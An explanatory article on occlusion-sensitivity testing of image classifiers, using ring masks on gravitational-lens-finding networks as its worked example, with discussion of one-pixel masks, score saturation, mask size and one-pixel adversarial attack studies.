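# Occlusion sensitivity with ring and disk masks: testing which image regions a deep network relies on

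## Occlusion tests and the lens-finding example

Occlusion sensitivity is the change in a network's output when someone hides part of its input. Researchers measure it to find out which regions of a picture influence an image classifier, a trained program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes. They cover a region, run the network again and compare the two outputs. The test needs no access to the network's inner workings, and the covered region can have any shape. Most testers slide a small square across the picture, but rings and disks around the centre often work better for pictures with a single round object in the middle, which are common in astronomy and eye imaging.

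### From pixels to a score

A classifier takes in an image as a grid of numbers. A colour photograph has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, while an astronomical image has one for each filter, or band, the telescope observed through. Image classifiers are usually convolutional networks, in which each layer slides small learned filters over the previous layer's output to produce grids of responses called feature maps. These maps become coarser and more abstract in later layers. The last layer condenses them into one number per class, the logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. A larger logit means more evidence for the class.

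A function called softmax then turns the logits into scores. With two classes whose logits are a and b, the first class gets the score

exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

and the second class gets the remainder. The scores lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so it is tempting to read them as probabilities, although nothing in the formula guarantees that nine in ten images with a score of 0.9 really belong to the class. If the tester knows the true class of an image, the score for that class is the correct-class score. A perfect classifier would reach 1 on every image.

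The result of an occlusion test depends on whether it measures the logits or the score. With two classes, the score depends only on the gap a − b between the logits. A mask that reduces the gap from 4 to 3 lowers the score from 0.98 to 0.95, while one that reduces it from 1 to 0 lowers the score from 0.73 to 0.50. A test that records only scores will therefore understate how much evidence a mask removes from an image that the network classifies by a wide margin. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of methods that divide a prediction among its inputs, takes the logit as the quantity to explain. Much applied work uses the score because it is easier to read.

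### The occlusion test

A saliency map is an image that marks how much each location matters to a network's output. There are several ways to compute one, including methods that use derivatives and hide nothing. The occlusion version goes as follows. Run the network on the intact image x and record the output f(x), which may be a logit or a score. Choose a mask M, meaning the set of pixels to hide, and overwrite those pixels with some fill value such as zero or grey. Run the network on the altered image and subtract:

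R(M) = f(x) − f(x with M hidden)

Repeating this with the mask in other positions gives an R for each spot. If covering a spot lowers the score from 0.97 to 0.60, R for that spot is 0.37. A positive R means the hidden pixels supported the class, and a negative R means they counted against it. An R near zero is harder to interpret, since the rest of the image may supply the same evidence.

Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, give the same formula using an indicator m that equals 1 inside the mask and 0 outside. They multiply the image by 1 − m, which fills the masked region with zeros. Assigning each R to the region its mask covered produces the saliency map. Fleuret notes in *Visualizing the processing in the input* that the method takes a lot of computing time because the network has to run once for every mask position. A 100 by 100 pixel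 image with a mask that moves one pixel at a time requires about 10,000 runs.

The grey square comes from Zeiler and Fergus's *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013; conference version 2014). They worried that a classifier could get the right label from an object's surroundings without locating the object. They trained an eight-layer network on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, slid the square over test photographs and recorded the score for the correct class at every position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a tennis ball, the score fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face. If the ball was still visible, the most probable label became "tennis ball".

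Zeiler and Fergus also recorded how the occluding square affected the strongest feature map in a late layer. In a photograph of a car, that map responded most to the lettering on the bodywork, but the score depended most on the wheel. In a picture with both faces and a dog, the map responded most to the faces, but the score depended on the dog. They concluded that the network does localise objects, but they show only three photographs, which is weak support for a general claim. The car and dog examples do show that a feature map can respond most strongly to one part of an image while the output depends on another, so finding out what the output depends on requires measuring the output itself.

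A map like this describes only one photograph. Averaging such maps over thousands of photographs would produce a blur, because the dog's face is in a different place each time. In a small follow-up experiment, Zeiler and Fergus avoided this problem by positioning the mask relative to the object. They took five photographs of dogs facing the camera, hid the same part of the face in each, and measured how consistently the network's internal features changed from dog to dog (a lower number means more consistency). In the fifth layer the figures were 0.067 for the right eye, 0.069 for the left eye and 0.079 for the nose, against 0.107 for randomly chosen parts. By the seventh layer the difference had almost disappeared. Five dogs are too few to prove much, but the same design can be used with larger samples. If a mask covers the same part of the object in every image, its effects can be averaged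 across images.

Averaging the score over a test set gives a curve of mean score against some property of the mask. An occlusion map describes one prediction, while this curve describes the network's behavior across a population of images. The mean can hide variation between images, however. A mean score of 0.75 could come from a test set in which every image scores 0.75, or from one in which three quarters of the images score 1 and the rest score 0. The standard deviation is zero in the first case and 0.43 in the second, so the spread has to be reported with the mean.

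### Gravitational lenses and the networks that find them

The averaging works unusually well in one example from astronomy. In *Exploring the interpretability of deep neural networks used for gravitational lens finding*, Jacobs, Glazebrook and colleagues (2021) examined two networks that decide whether an image contains a gravitational lens.

A gravitational lens is a massive object, usually a galaxy, whose gravity bends the light of something far behind it. If the bending is strong enough, the background source appears as several images or as long arcs around the lens. A source exactly behind a circular lens appears as a complete ring, because the light can reach the observer equally well past every side; Saha, Sluse and colleagues (2024), in *Essentials of strong gravitational lensing*, illustrate this with a diagram of the converging rays. The angular radius of that ring is the Einstein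 radius. For a circular lens, Treu (2026), in *Cosmology with strong gravitational lenses*, gives it as

θ = √( (4GM / c²) × B / (D × S) )

where M is the mass inside the ring, G the gravitational constant, c the speed of light, D the distance to the lens, S the distance to the source and B the distance between the two. More mass makes a bigger ring. Galaxies produce radii of the order of arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree), and a worked example in *Gravitational Lensing in Astronomy* gives about 1.8 arcseconds for a galaxy of a trillion solar masses at a typical distance. Alignment is rarely perfect, so complete rings are uncommon, but the arcs and multiple images still lie at roughly the Einstein radius.

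Lenses are too rare for anyone to find them all by eye. According to ESA's *Euclid lays the foundation for its best-ever 3D map of the Universe*, only one galaxy in several thousand acts as a lens, and the first major data release from the Euclid space telescope contains around 15,000 lenses among more than a billion objects. Machine learning and thousands of volunteers sorted them. The networks that Jacobs and colleagues probed come from an earlier search of images from the Dark Energy Survey, which covered 5,000 square degrees of sky from the ground. Jacobs, Collett and colleagues (2019) describe their search in *An extended catalog of galaxy-galaxy strong gravitational lenses discovered in DES*. It scored 7.9 million objects and contributed most of a catalogue of 511 candidates.

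The same search shows why it matters what a lens-finder relies on. Its networks correctly classified over 99% of held-out images like those used in training. Two of the networks gave the top score of 1.0 to the same 1,175 survey images, and astronomers who inspected those images accepted 152 of them, about 13%, as probable or definite lenses. The gap is partly due to the rarity of lenses, since even a very low error rate produces many false alarms among millions of galaxies. The networks may also have learned something peculiar to the simulations, which testing on more simulations cannot reveal.

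Each image in the 2021 study is a cutout of 100 by 100 pixels, which is 26.3 arcseconds wide at 0.263 arcseconds per pixel. The data come in four bands, g, r, i and z, although the paper's section on colour mentions three. Jacobs and colleagues consider Einstein radii between 1.0 and 2.7 arcseconds typical of the lenses detectable in this survey. That is about 4 to 10 pixels, so nearly all the features that distinguish a lens are close to the centre of the image. The atmosphere and the telescope blur each point of light to a width of about 0.9 to 1.1 arcseconds in the g, r and i bands, or three to four pixels.

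The two networks have the same architecture, with ten convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones and over 12 million parameters. The 2019 paper describes networks with four convolutional layers, so the probed networks may not be exactly the ones that produced the catalogue. Each network was trained on about 150,000 simulated lenses and a similar number of non-lenses. The simulated lenses combine real images of large elliptical galaxies, the most common kind of lens, with the distorted light of a simulated background source.

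The two networks differ in their non-lens training examples. Network A trained against elliptical galaxies with no background source added. The same kind of galaxy appears in both classes, so only the added light separates a lens from a non-lens. Network B trained against objects picked at random from the survey, including spirals, merging galaxies and stars. A large elliptical in the middle is already a useful clue here, but the network also had to learn that spiral arms are not lensed arcs. Jacobs and colleagues had used both kinds of negative example in 2019 for these reasons. The difference matters for occlusion because a mask over the central galaxy removes evidence that was useful for Network B's training task but mostly not for Network A's.

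Jacobs and colleagues assembled a test set of 5,000 simulated lenses, 5,000 elliptical galaxies, 5,000 real objects of all types and 500 known lenses or strong candidates, none of which were used in training. Their occlusion curves cover only simulated lenses and non-lenses, though they ran other tests on 116 real lens candidates, adding noise and blur and altering colours. The occlusion results therefore show how the networks respond to simulated light, and applying them to real lenses assumes that the simulations are realistic enough.

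### The sensitivity probe

Jacobs and colleagues call their method a sensitivity probe. They change the image in a way that a single number p controls, such as the width of a blur or the radius of a mask. For each value of p, they apply the change to every image in the test set, run the network, and record the correct-class score. They then plot the mean and standard deviation of the scores against p. When the output f is the correct-class score, this amounts to averaging the occlusion formula over images. The mean of R at a given p is the mean score without a mask minus the mean score at that p, so it equals the depth of the curve's dip below the unmasked mean.

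The paper often refers to the plotted mean score as "accuracy", which can mislead readers. An image with a correct-class score of 0.6 counts as fully correct when measuring accuracy but contributes only 0.6 to the mean score, so the mean score can fall to 0.75 without a quarter of the images changing class.

The probe's second mode leaves the test images unchanged and sorts them by a known property. Jacobs and colleagues sorted about 10,000 simulated lenses into 30 bins by Einstein radius, and the mean score hardly varied between 1.0 and 2.7 arcseconds. The networks therefore recognise small and large rings about equally well. This does not show whether light at the Einstein radius matters to them, because finding which parts of an image they rely on requires hiding parts of it.

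Sorting by one property at a time also has limits, as a more recent lens-finder suggests. *LUMA* (2026) describes an attempt to predict a network's mistakes from each lens's physical parameters, including the Einstein radius. Together, the parameters predicted fairly well whether the network would be right, and nonlinear models did substantially better than linear ones. A flat curve for a single parameter does not rule out such combined or nonlinear effects.

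Jacobs and colleagues defined their occlusion masks by distance from the centre of the cutout, because that distance means nearly the same thing in every image. The lens galaxy sits at the centre and its light fades outwards, while the lensed images gather near the Einstein radius. Their direction from the centre is arbitrary, so an arc may lie above the galaxy in one image and to its left in the next. A square mask at a fixed position would cover an arc in some images and empty sky in others, and the average would mix the two. A ring mask hides the pixels between an inner and an outer radius, and a disk mask hides everything within a given radius. This also requires fewer tests, since in steps of one pixel there are only about 50 radii between the centre and the edge of the frame, compared with 10,000 positions for a sliding mask. However, a ring mask covers the arc together with whatever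 else lies at the same distance, including the second image of the source on the far side of the galaxy, so the test cannot show which of them the score depended on.

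## Why hiding a single pixel changes almost nothing

A map made with one-pixel masks would show finer detail than any other occlusion map. Jacobs and colleagues considered using such masks for their lens-finders but chose larger ones because they judged that a single pixel would have a negligible effect on the output. They give no measurement to support this. They are probably right for most pixels in most images, but the effect is small for several unrelated reasons, and a larger mask does not address all of them. Some evidence seems to contradict the claim. A few published maps made with one-pixel masks are quite readable, and a carefully chosen change to one pixel can make a network misclassify a photograph.

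### One pixel set to zero

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, call the one-pixel version of the test Occlusion-1. It is the occlusion formula with a single input value xᵢ as the mask and zero as the fill value:

Rᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ = 0)

This difference equals the pixel's value times an average slope. To see why, let g(t) be the network's output when pixel i has the value t and the rest of the image stays as it was. Then Rᵢ is g(xᵢ) − g(0). The difference between two values of a smooth function is the integral of its derivative, so

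Rᵢ = ∫ g′(t) dt from 0 to xᵢ = xᵢ × (average of g′ between 0 and xᵢ)

Here g′ is the gradient of the output with respect to that pixel, the rate at which the output changes as the pixel gets slightly brighter. Hiding a pixel in the four-band Dark Energy Survey cutouts sets four numbers to zero, one per band, so the effect is a sum of four such products, with each gradient averaged along the path where all four values shrink together.

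A pixel can therefore have a small effect because it is faint or because the output hardly responds to it. A pixel that is already zero gets an R of zero however steep the slope is. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference between slope and contribution with two investments. Capital after ten years is 1.05 times the first investment plus 10 times the second, so the second has the steeper slope. But someone who put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second gets 105,000 from the first and 10,000 from the second, which are the values Occlusion-1 would return.

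The average slope also depends on the rest of the image, which stays the same throughout. If we darken one pixel of an arc, the network still receives all the other pixels.

### An arc of 150 pixels

Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2019) point out in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* that an object with one pixel missing is still easy to identify. They note that a complete test would have to remove every possible combination of pixels, which is not feasible. There are about 10⁴⁴ ways to choose 75 pixels out of 150, and a lens cutout has 10,000 pixels.

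A made-up lens shows how small the single-pixel effect can be. Suppose the lens logit exceeds the non-lens logit by 6, and call this gap the logit. It consists of a bias of −2, the network's output without any arc, and 8 units of evidence spread evenly over 150 arc pixels. That is roughly the area of a complete ring 3.7 pixels wide with a radius of 6.5 pixels, which would be a fairly ordinary lens in this survey. Each pixel contributes 8/150, or about 0.053 units.

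| Arc pixels hidden | Logit | Score | Drop in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.00 | 0.9975 | 0 |
| 1 | 5.95 | 0.9974 | 0.0001 |
| 16 | 5.15 | 0.9942 | 0.0033 |
| 75 | 2.00 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 150 | −2.00 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

Without the arc, the network would classify this image as a non-lens. Yet hiding any single pixel of the arc changes the score by no more than about 0.00014. The tester has to hide 113 of the arc's 150 pixels before the score falls below 0.5.

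Hiding one pixel barely changes the score, partly because each pixel holds less than 1% of the evidence and partly because the score saturates, flattening near 1. The slope of the score s with respect to the logit is s(1 − s), which is about 0.0025 at a logit of 6 and 0.25 at a logit of 0, so hiding the same pixel would lower the score about 100 times as much in an image on the boundary between the classes. Saturation also distorts the comparison between larger masks. Hiding the first 75 pixels lowers the score by 0.12 and hiding the other 75 lowers it by a further 0.76, although both halves of the arc hold the same amount of evidence.

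Recording the logit avoids this distortion. Each arc pixel then gets its correct value of 0.053, which is still small, and the 150 values add up to 8. With scores, the 150 separate drops add up to 0.02, while hiding the whole arc lowers the score by 0.88.

The example assumes that evidence adds up in the logit, but a trained network may also respond to combinations of regions. Ancona and colleagues tested how well single-pixel values predict the effect of removing many pixels in real networks. For each n, they drew 100 random sets of n input values from an image and summed the Occlusion-1 values in each set. They correlated these sums with the actual change in output when all n values were set to zero together, and averaged the correlation over a thousand samples per dataset. The correlation is perfect for n = 1 by definition, and it fell steadily as n grew.

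Ancona and colleagues also removed pixels one after another from an image of a handwritten digit. At first, the output changed fastest when they followed the Occlusion-1 ranking, but after about 20 pixels, the Integrated Gradients ranking had the larger effect. Integrated Gradients averages gradients while the whole image fades in from zero. They suggest that some pixels matter little individually but a lot as a group. This result comes from one image, but it is what we would expect from the 150-pixel example.

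### Blur, resampling and pooling

In the example each pixel holds its own share of the evidence, but neighbouring pixels in a real image carry much the same information, so hiding one may remove even less. The blur in the Dark Energy Survey images is three to four pixels wide. If the blur is Gaussian and one arcsecond wide at half its peak height, the brightest pixel receives about 6% of the light from a point source, and the pixel next to it receives over 80% as much. A network with filters that cover several pixels could estimate a hidden pixel's value quite well from the surrounding ones.

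Another test by Jacobs and colleagues suggests that their networks rely mainly on coarser structure. They blurred the test images further, and both networks kept recognising simulated lenses until the blurring kernel was about 5 pixels wide. The networks lost some confidence when the simulated arcs were sharper than those in the training set, so fine detail has some influence. But changing the sharpness alters every pixel of the arc at once, unlike hiding a single pixel.

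Resampling can create near-copies of a pixel. In *Detecting gravitational lenses using machine learning*, Wilde, Serjeant and colleagues (2022) trained lens-finders on simulated images from the Euclid telescope, whose near-infrared pixels are three times as wide as its visible-light pixels. One of their networks, OU-200, takes images of 200 by 200 pixels, so they had to enlarge the near-infrared images to fit the finer grid. Each original near-infrared pixel became a block of about nine similar ones. Hiding one would leave eight near-copies, so Wilde and colleagues used a mask of 4 by 4 pixels for OU-200.

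Many convolutional networks contain pooling layers, which can further reduce the effect of hiding a pixel. These layers shrink a feature map by summarising small blocks of it. Max pooling keeps the largest response in each block, often 2 by 2. If hiding a pixel weakens that response, the pooled value can fall no lower than the second-largest response, and the drop is small because neighbouring responses tend to be similar. If hiding the pixel weakens a smaller response, the pooled value does not change. Average pooling over a 6 by 6 block passes on 1/36 of a change in one response. The smaller network of Wilde and colleagues, OU-66, has three max-pooling layers and reduces the 17,424 numbers it receives per image to 120 before its fully connected layers.

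The effect of changing one pixel is not always diluted, however. In *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, Vargas and Su (2019) altered one pixel in small photographs and followed the difference through the layers of a ResNet, a common type of deep convolutional network. In one photograph, the disturbance spread from a single spot to strongly affect more than a quarter of the last layer's map, and the predicted class changed. In another, it had nearly vanished by the last layer. In a third, it remained strong throughout, but the score for the correct class fell only from 100% to 99%. Averaged over many images, the disturbance looked much the same whether the predicted class changed (318 cases) or not (682 cases). A large change inside the network is therefore weak evidence of a large change in the output. Vargas and Su used pixel colours meant to cause errors, so their results do not show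 how often the effect of setting an ordinary pixel to zero would spread in this way.

### Readable maps from one-pixel masks

Although hiding a single pixel barely changes the score, a map of these small changes can still show a clear pattern. Wilde and colleagues made such maps for OU-66, a network that takes images of 66 by 66 pixels at 0.3 arcseconds per pixel. They hid each pixel in turn, which takes 4,356 runs per image, and coloured it blue if hiding it lowered the lens score and red if hiding it raised the score. In images that the network confidently classified as lenses, blue tended to follow the arcs and rings. In spiral galaxies, the map marked the arms as evidence against a lens. Images classified as non-lenses typically had a red centre surrounded by a faint, broken blue ring about 10 arcseconds across, which Wilde and colleagues interpret as the network searching for a lens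 in the noise.

The colours do not show how large these effects were, because Wilde and colleagues scaled each map separately. The largest drop in an image gets the strongest blue whether it is 0.5 or 0.0001. The 150-pixel lens would produce an excellent map, with all its arc pixels deep blue and the background white, although no pixel changes the score by more than 0.00014. Such tiny differences are measurable because a trained network usually gives the same output each time it receives the same image. Computers often store scores with a precision of about 0.00000006 near 1, far finer than the drop in the example. At a logit of 20, though, the scores before and after masking would both round to exactly 1, and the arc would disappear from the map.

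The maps of Wilde and colleagues show that one-pixel masks can locate relevant pixels, but not that any of those pixels had a large effect on the score. A shared colour scale, or the largest drop in score printed beside each map, would have shown how large the effect was.

Wilde and colleagues also simulated lenses with two complete rings. Where the lens score was 0.99 or higher, the output was fairly robust to the mask. Masking a few positions in the centre or along the arcs had a dramatic effect, but masking the rest of the image had a weak and roughly even effect. Saturation or redundancy between the two rings would explain this, but these explanations are hard to tell apart because the maps show the score and not the logit.

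### One-pixel attacks

The strongest counter-evidence comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a network fail. In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) changed only one pixel per image. They started with 400 random candidates, each a position and a colour, and repeatedly combined them to produce new ones, keeping whichever did more damage. The search ran for up to 100 rounds and needed only the network's output scores.

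Su and colleagues tested three networks on 32 by 32 pixel photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with ten classes. Among images that the networks had classified correctly, altering one pixel changed the predicted class in 22.6%, 35.2% and 31.4% of cases. The average was 68% on a noisier version of the dataset from the competition site Kaggle, but those images included some that the networks had already misclassified. AlexNet, an older network, changed its prediction on 16% of 105 larger photographs, which were 227 by 227 pixels. That figure might have been higher with a longer search, since they kept the same limit on the search for images with 50 times as many pixels.

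These results rule out any general claim that a single pixel cannot matter. They are less of a problem for the claim about occlusion, because the attack has more freedom than Occlusion-1. Changing a pixel from xᵢ to v changes the output by (v − xᵢ) times the average slope between the two values. Occlusion-1 always sets v to zero and reports the result for every pixel, including the many that have no effect. The attack searches all positions and colours for the most damaging combination, and a successful search took between 12,400 and 25,600 runs on average. The average change was 123 to 158 per colour channel, on a scale that ends at 255, so a typical attack adds a bright or strangely coloured dot. Occlusion is meant to remove evidence, although the occluded pixel can itself look like an odd dark dot, depending on the fill value and the surroundings.

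Vargas and Su's follow-up helps show how unusual the damaging pixels are. They took images with a successful attack and applied the same colour change to a different pixel. The change still worked at a random position in 3.1% of cases for a ResNet and 4.9% for LeNet, a much older and smaller network. So about 19 in 20 positions were harmless, even in vulnerable images and with a colour known to be harmful. The change worked more often on an adjacent pixel, in 31.3% of cases for the ResNet and 33.1% for LeNet. Vargas and Su attribute this to adjacent pixels feeding into many of the same filters, which fits the idea that the network responds to small neighbourhoods more than to individual pixels.

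Random search succeeded more often than one might expect from these percentages. Su and colleagues also tried random pixels with random colours many times on each Kaggle image, and at least one try succeeded for between 16% and 50% of the images, depending on the network. That many attempts can find even rare weak points. A one-pixel occlusion map also tests every position, so it may contain a few isolated strong values that reflect such weak points more than the object in the picture.

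Like accuracy, the success rate counts only changes of class, not the size of the drop in score. In one of Vargas and Su's failed attacks, changing one pixel lowered the confidence from 99% to 52%, which is a large effect but does not count as a success. Neither paper tested lens-finders, and one pixel is a much smaller part of a 100 by 100 cutout than of a CIFAR-10 photograph. A few pixels in a few lens images could probably have large effects too, but they are unlikely to lie at the same place in every image, so they would contribute little to a curve averaged over thousands of lenses.

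### Choosing the size of the mask

A larger mask removes more evidence and also covers the neighbours that could have replaced a hidden pixel. It is less precise, though, because a drop in the score could come from any part of the mask. Ancona and colleagues slid grey squares of several sizes over the same image, and the maps concentrated on the main subject only when the squares were large.

The network may really have been using the background, so this result doesn't show that larger squares give more accurate maps. Ancona and colleagues themselves warn that people tend to prefer explanations that match their expectations. Someone who adjusts the mask until the map looks sensible could hide a fault in the network.

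Medical researchers have often had to choose the mask size by trial. Li, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Siamese neural networks for continuous disease severity evaluation and change detection*, trained networks to measure how much two medical images differ in disease severity. They used masks of 8 by 8 pixels for retinal photographs of premature babies and 32 by 32 pixels for knee X-rays, though both kinds of image were 224 by 224 pixels. They chose these sizes empirically, as a compromise between spatial detail and noise, and do not report how the maps changed with other sizes. A small mask may have been enough for the retinal images because they showed only blood vessels, which another network had extracted, whereas a narrowed knee joint is a much broader feature.

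Combining several mask sizes avoids having to pick one. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, studied networks that predict how authentic people will find an AI-generated image. They centred square masks 3, 17 and 65 pixels wide on every pixel of a 224 by 224 image, filled them with zeros, and averaged the three drops in the predicted rating. They intended the small mask to capture fine detail and the large one to capture coarse structure. But the largest mask covers 4,225 pixels and the smallest only 9. If evidence is even roughly additive across pixels, the largest mask will dominate a plain average and the fine detail will be hard to see. Three separate maps would preserve it. The method also requires about 150,000 runs per image for each network. Re Depaolini and Hasson needed around two hours per image for their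 60 trained variants, so they ran the full set on only a small sample.

The image can narrow the choice of mask size before anyone looks at a map. If a mask is narrower than the blur, or than a block of resampled copies, the pixels next to it still contain much of the information it hides. A mask wider than the feature of interest cannot separate that feature from its surroundings. Wilde and colleagues had both problems with the same 4 by 4 mask when they applied OU-200 to real lenses with two background sources. In one lens, the rings were so large that perhaps no single mask position removed enough to matter. In another, the arcs were small compared with the mask, and the map was difficult to interpret.

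For a lens in the Dark Energy Survey, the usable range of mask sizes is narrow because the blur is about 4 pixels wide and the typical Einstein radius is 4 to 10 pixels. A square also fits a ring badly. In the example with a 150-pixel arc, a 4 by 4 square entirely on the arc lowers the score from 0.9975 to 0.9942, because 134 arc pixels remain visible. A square would have to be about 17 pixels wide to hide the whole ring, and it would also cover the lens galaxy.

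## Ring masks at different radii

In the made-up lens with 150 arc pixels, a ring mask between 4 and 9 pixels from the centre hides the whole arc. The ring covers about 204 pixels, while a square large enough to hide the arc covers 289, and the ring leaves the middle of the lens galaxy visible. With a real network, nobody knows in advance which radius matters, so the tester tries many.

### Building a ring curve

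The test needs a set of images with known classes, a centre for each image, a ring width w and a list of inner radii. For each inner radius r, the tester does the following:

1. In every image, overwrite the pixels whose distance d from the centre satisfies r ≤ d < r + w.
2. Run the network on all the altered images and record the correct-class scores.
3. Calculate the mean and standard deviation of those scores.

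Plotting the mean against r gives the ring curve, and a run without a mask gives the baseline. Lenses and non-lenses need separate curves because, in a test set with equal numbers of both, a drop that affects only the lenses would look half as deep in a combined curve.

*Sensie* (Jacobs, 2020) describes the software used for the lens-finder tests. The software plots the curve and can also fit a straight line to it, reporting the slope with 50% and 95% credible intervals. Jacobs warns that the fit is less meaningful when the relationship is not linear. This is a serious limitation for ring curves, because if a curve falls and then recovers by the same amount, the fitted slope can be zero however deep the dip is.

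The uncertainty of the mean is much smaller than the standard deviation. At a mean of 0.75, the largest possible standard deviation is 0.43, so the standard error for 300 images would be at most 0.43/√300, or about 0.025. A dip of 0.25 is therefore much too deep to be sampling noise, even in a fairly small test set.

The tester can also turn the ring results back into a map. *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* (2023) gives a procedure that works with masks of any shape. It calculates the relative loss, which is 1 minus the masked score divided by the original score, and adds this to every pixel that the mask hid. With rings, the result would be a set of concentric circles. If the rings overlap, the tester also needs to divide each pixel's total by the number of rings that covered it. For example, when 5-pixel rings move outwards one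 pixel at a time, only one covers the exact centre, while five cover any pixel 4 to 50 pixels away. Without the division, the centre would look unimportant just because fewer rings covered it. The procedure also divides the finished map by its total, so the map no longer shows how large the losses were.

### Which objects suit a ring mask

A ring mask treats all directions alike, so it suits objects whose class does not depend on their orientation. Handwritten digits are a poor match, since a 6 turned upside down is a 9. Jacobs gives an example of a digit classifier whose scores depend strongly on the rotation of the image. Rotating the test images is an easy check to run before a ring test. If the scores hardly change, the network's output probably does not depend on the object's orientation, although it may still depend on how features are arranged around the ring. To test for that, one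 could hide half of the ring at a time, lining up the hidden half with the brightest arc in each image. This is feasible for simulated lenses because the simulation records where the arcs are.

Features away from the centre are harder to detect with ring masks. The lens cutouts contain unrelated galaxies, stars and image artefacts. Suppose a network relied on a companion galaxy that could be anywhere in the frame. A 5-pixel ring with an inner radius of 10 pixels covers 4% of the frame, so it would hide the companion in roughly 4% of the images. If hiding it lowered the score by 0.5, the mean would fall by only 0.02. The ring curve would look flat even though the network depended heavily on the companion. A sliding square, with one map per image, would be much more likely to find it.

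### The lens-finder results

Jacobs and colleagues used inner radii from 0 to 50 pixels. They set the hidden pixels to zero, and this fill value can itself affect the scores. For simulated lenses, the mean correct-class score fell to about 0.75 at an inner radius of 1.3 arcseconds, or 5 pixels, and it fell by more than 10% for inner radii between 0.5 and 1.7 arcseconds. For non-lenses, the rings had no effect at any radius in either network. The text gives one figure for the lowest mean score, without separating the two networks, and does not state the spread at that radius.

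Jacobs and colleagues report that the light between 1.3 and 2.1 arcseconds was missing, so 1.3 arcseconds is the inner edge of the ring. The middle is at 1.7 arcseconds, but their summary gives 1.3 arcseconds as the typical Einstein radius at which the networks rely on information. Both numbers are well within the 1.0 to 2.7 arcsecond range for detectable lenses, so the general conclusion holds. Still, plotting the curve against the middle of the ring would make it easier to compare with the Einstein radii.

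The width of the rings is unclear. It is 5 pixels in the method section and in the caption of an example image, but 3 in the conclusion. The stated gap fits a width of 3 pixels, or 0.8 arcseconds at 0.263 arcseconds per pixel, whereas a 5-pixel ring starting at 1.3 arcseconds would extend to 2.6. The abstract of the journal version, which Jacobs and colleagues published in *Astronomy and Computing* in January 2022, does not mention the width.

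The ring's width affects how to interpret a mean score of 0.75. As a rough illustration, suppose that the Einstein radii are spread evenly between 1.0 and 2.7 arcseconds, that the unmasked score is 1, and that a ring affects only lenses whose Einstein radius lies inside it. A 3-pixel ring starting at 1.3 arcseconds would then affect 46% of the lenses, and their mean score would have to fall to about 0.46 to bring the overall mean down to 0.75. A 5-pixel ring would affect 77% of the lenses, and their mean score would have to fall to about 0.68. The same dip could therefore come from a network whose scores for lenses with masked arcs average close to 0.5, or from one whose scores still favour the lens class.

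### Why non-lens scores did not change

A network can classify an image as a non-lens because it contains no arcs. In the made-up example, the network gives the non-lens class a score of 0.88 when there is no arc. Hiding part of such an image removes light but does not add an arc, so there is little reason for the non-lens score to fall. Masking would have even less effect in a data set like that of *LUMA*, where the background of the non-lens images looks largely featureless. Saturation may also hide some loss of evidence.

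Jacobs and colleagues take the flat non-lens curve as confirmation that the networks rely on lensed light. The curve does rule out the possibility that the network responds to a blank ring as it would to an Einstein ring, because the non-lens scores would then have fallen. But a blank ring might instead push every image towards the non-lens class, perhaps because the training set contained no such images. This would also lower the lens scores and leave the non-lens scores high, as observed.

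Their noise test gives some evidence against the artefact explanation for Network A. As they added more noise, Network A's scores moved towards 0.5 for both classes. If a blank ring affected Network A the way noise does, its non-lens scores should have fallen too, but they did not. The test doesn't help with Network B, whose scores moved further towards non-lens for all images as noise increased, because it already tends to classify degraded images as non-lenses.

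Jacobs and colleagues also conclude from the position of the dip that the training set has no concerning bias. A ring test cannot establish this, because it shows where the important light is but not which property of that light matters. The simulated arcs lie at these radii in the training lenses, so a network that had learned some unrealistic property of the simulated light would produce the same dip. The networks' lower confidence in arcs sharper than those in the training set is a problem of this kind. The survey images they searched were also sharper than the training images, and Jacobs and colleagues suspect that the search missed several lenses as a result.

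### Larger rings hide more pixels

A ring of fixed width covers more pixels the further out it is. Ignoring the edges of the frame, the number of hidden pixels is

N(r) = π(r + w)² − πr² = πw(2r + w)

which grows steadily with r.

| Inner radius (pixels) | Inner radius (arcseconds) | Pixels in a 3-pixel ring | Pixels in a 5-pixel ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 28 | 79 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 123 | 236 |
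| 10 | 2.6 | 217 | 393 |
| 20 | 5.3 | 405 | 707 |
| 45 | 11.8 | 877 | 1,492 |
| 50 | 13.2 | 690 (corners only) | 1,030 (corners only) |

A 5-pixel ring with an inner radius of 45 pixels just touches the edges of a 100 by 100 frame. With an inner radius of 50 pixels, most of the ring is still inside the frame, in the four corners. The corners extend to 71 pixels from the centre, so about 1,100 pixels lie beyond this ring and remain visible in every test. In images for a lens-finder, these pixels are mostly empty sky, but they might matter in other kinds of images.

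The number of hidden pixels cannot explain the dip at 5 pixels. If hiding more pixels were enough to lower the score, the curve would keep falling towards the edge of the frame, where the rings are about six times as large. This argument depends on the test having included the outer rings. According to the method section it did, but a table summarising the tests gives the range as only 0 to 2 arcseconds, which is less than 8 pixels. The table may be wrong, since it also gives the range of Einstein radii as 1.9 to 2.75 arcseconds, while the text gives 1.0 to 2.7.

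Close to the centre, the difference in area does distort the curve. At an inner radius of 0.5 arcseconds, a 5-pixel ring hides about 140 pixels and lowers the score by roughly 0.10. At 1.3 arcseconds, it hides 236 pixels and lowers the score by 0.25. The drop at 0.5 arcseconds is therefore 40% as large as the drop at 1.3, but 67% as large per hidden pixel, so some of the slope on the inner side of the dip reflects the size of the rings. On the outer side, accounting for area makes the relative slope steeper. At 1.7 arcseconds, the ring hides over 280 pixels and the score again drops by about 0.10, so the loss per pixel is only a third of its value at the dip.

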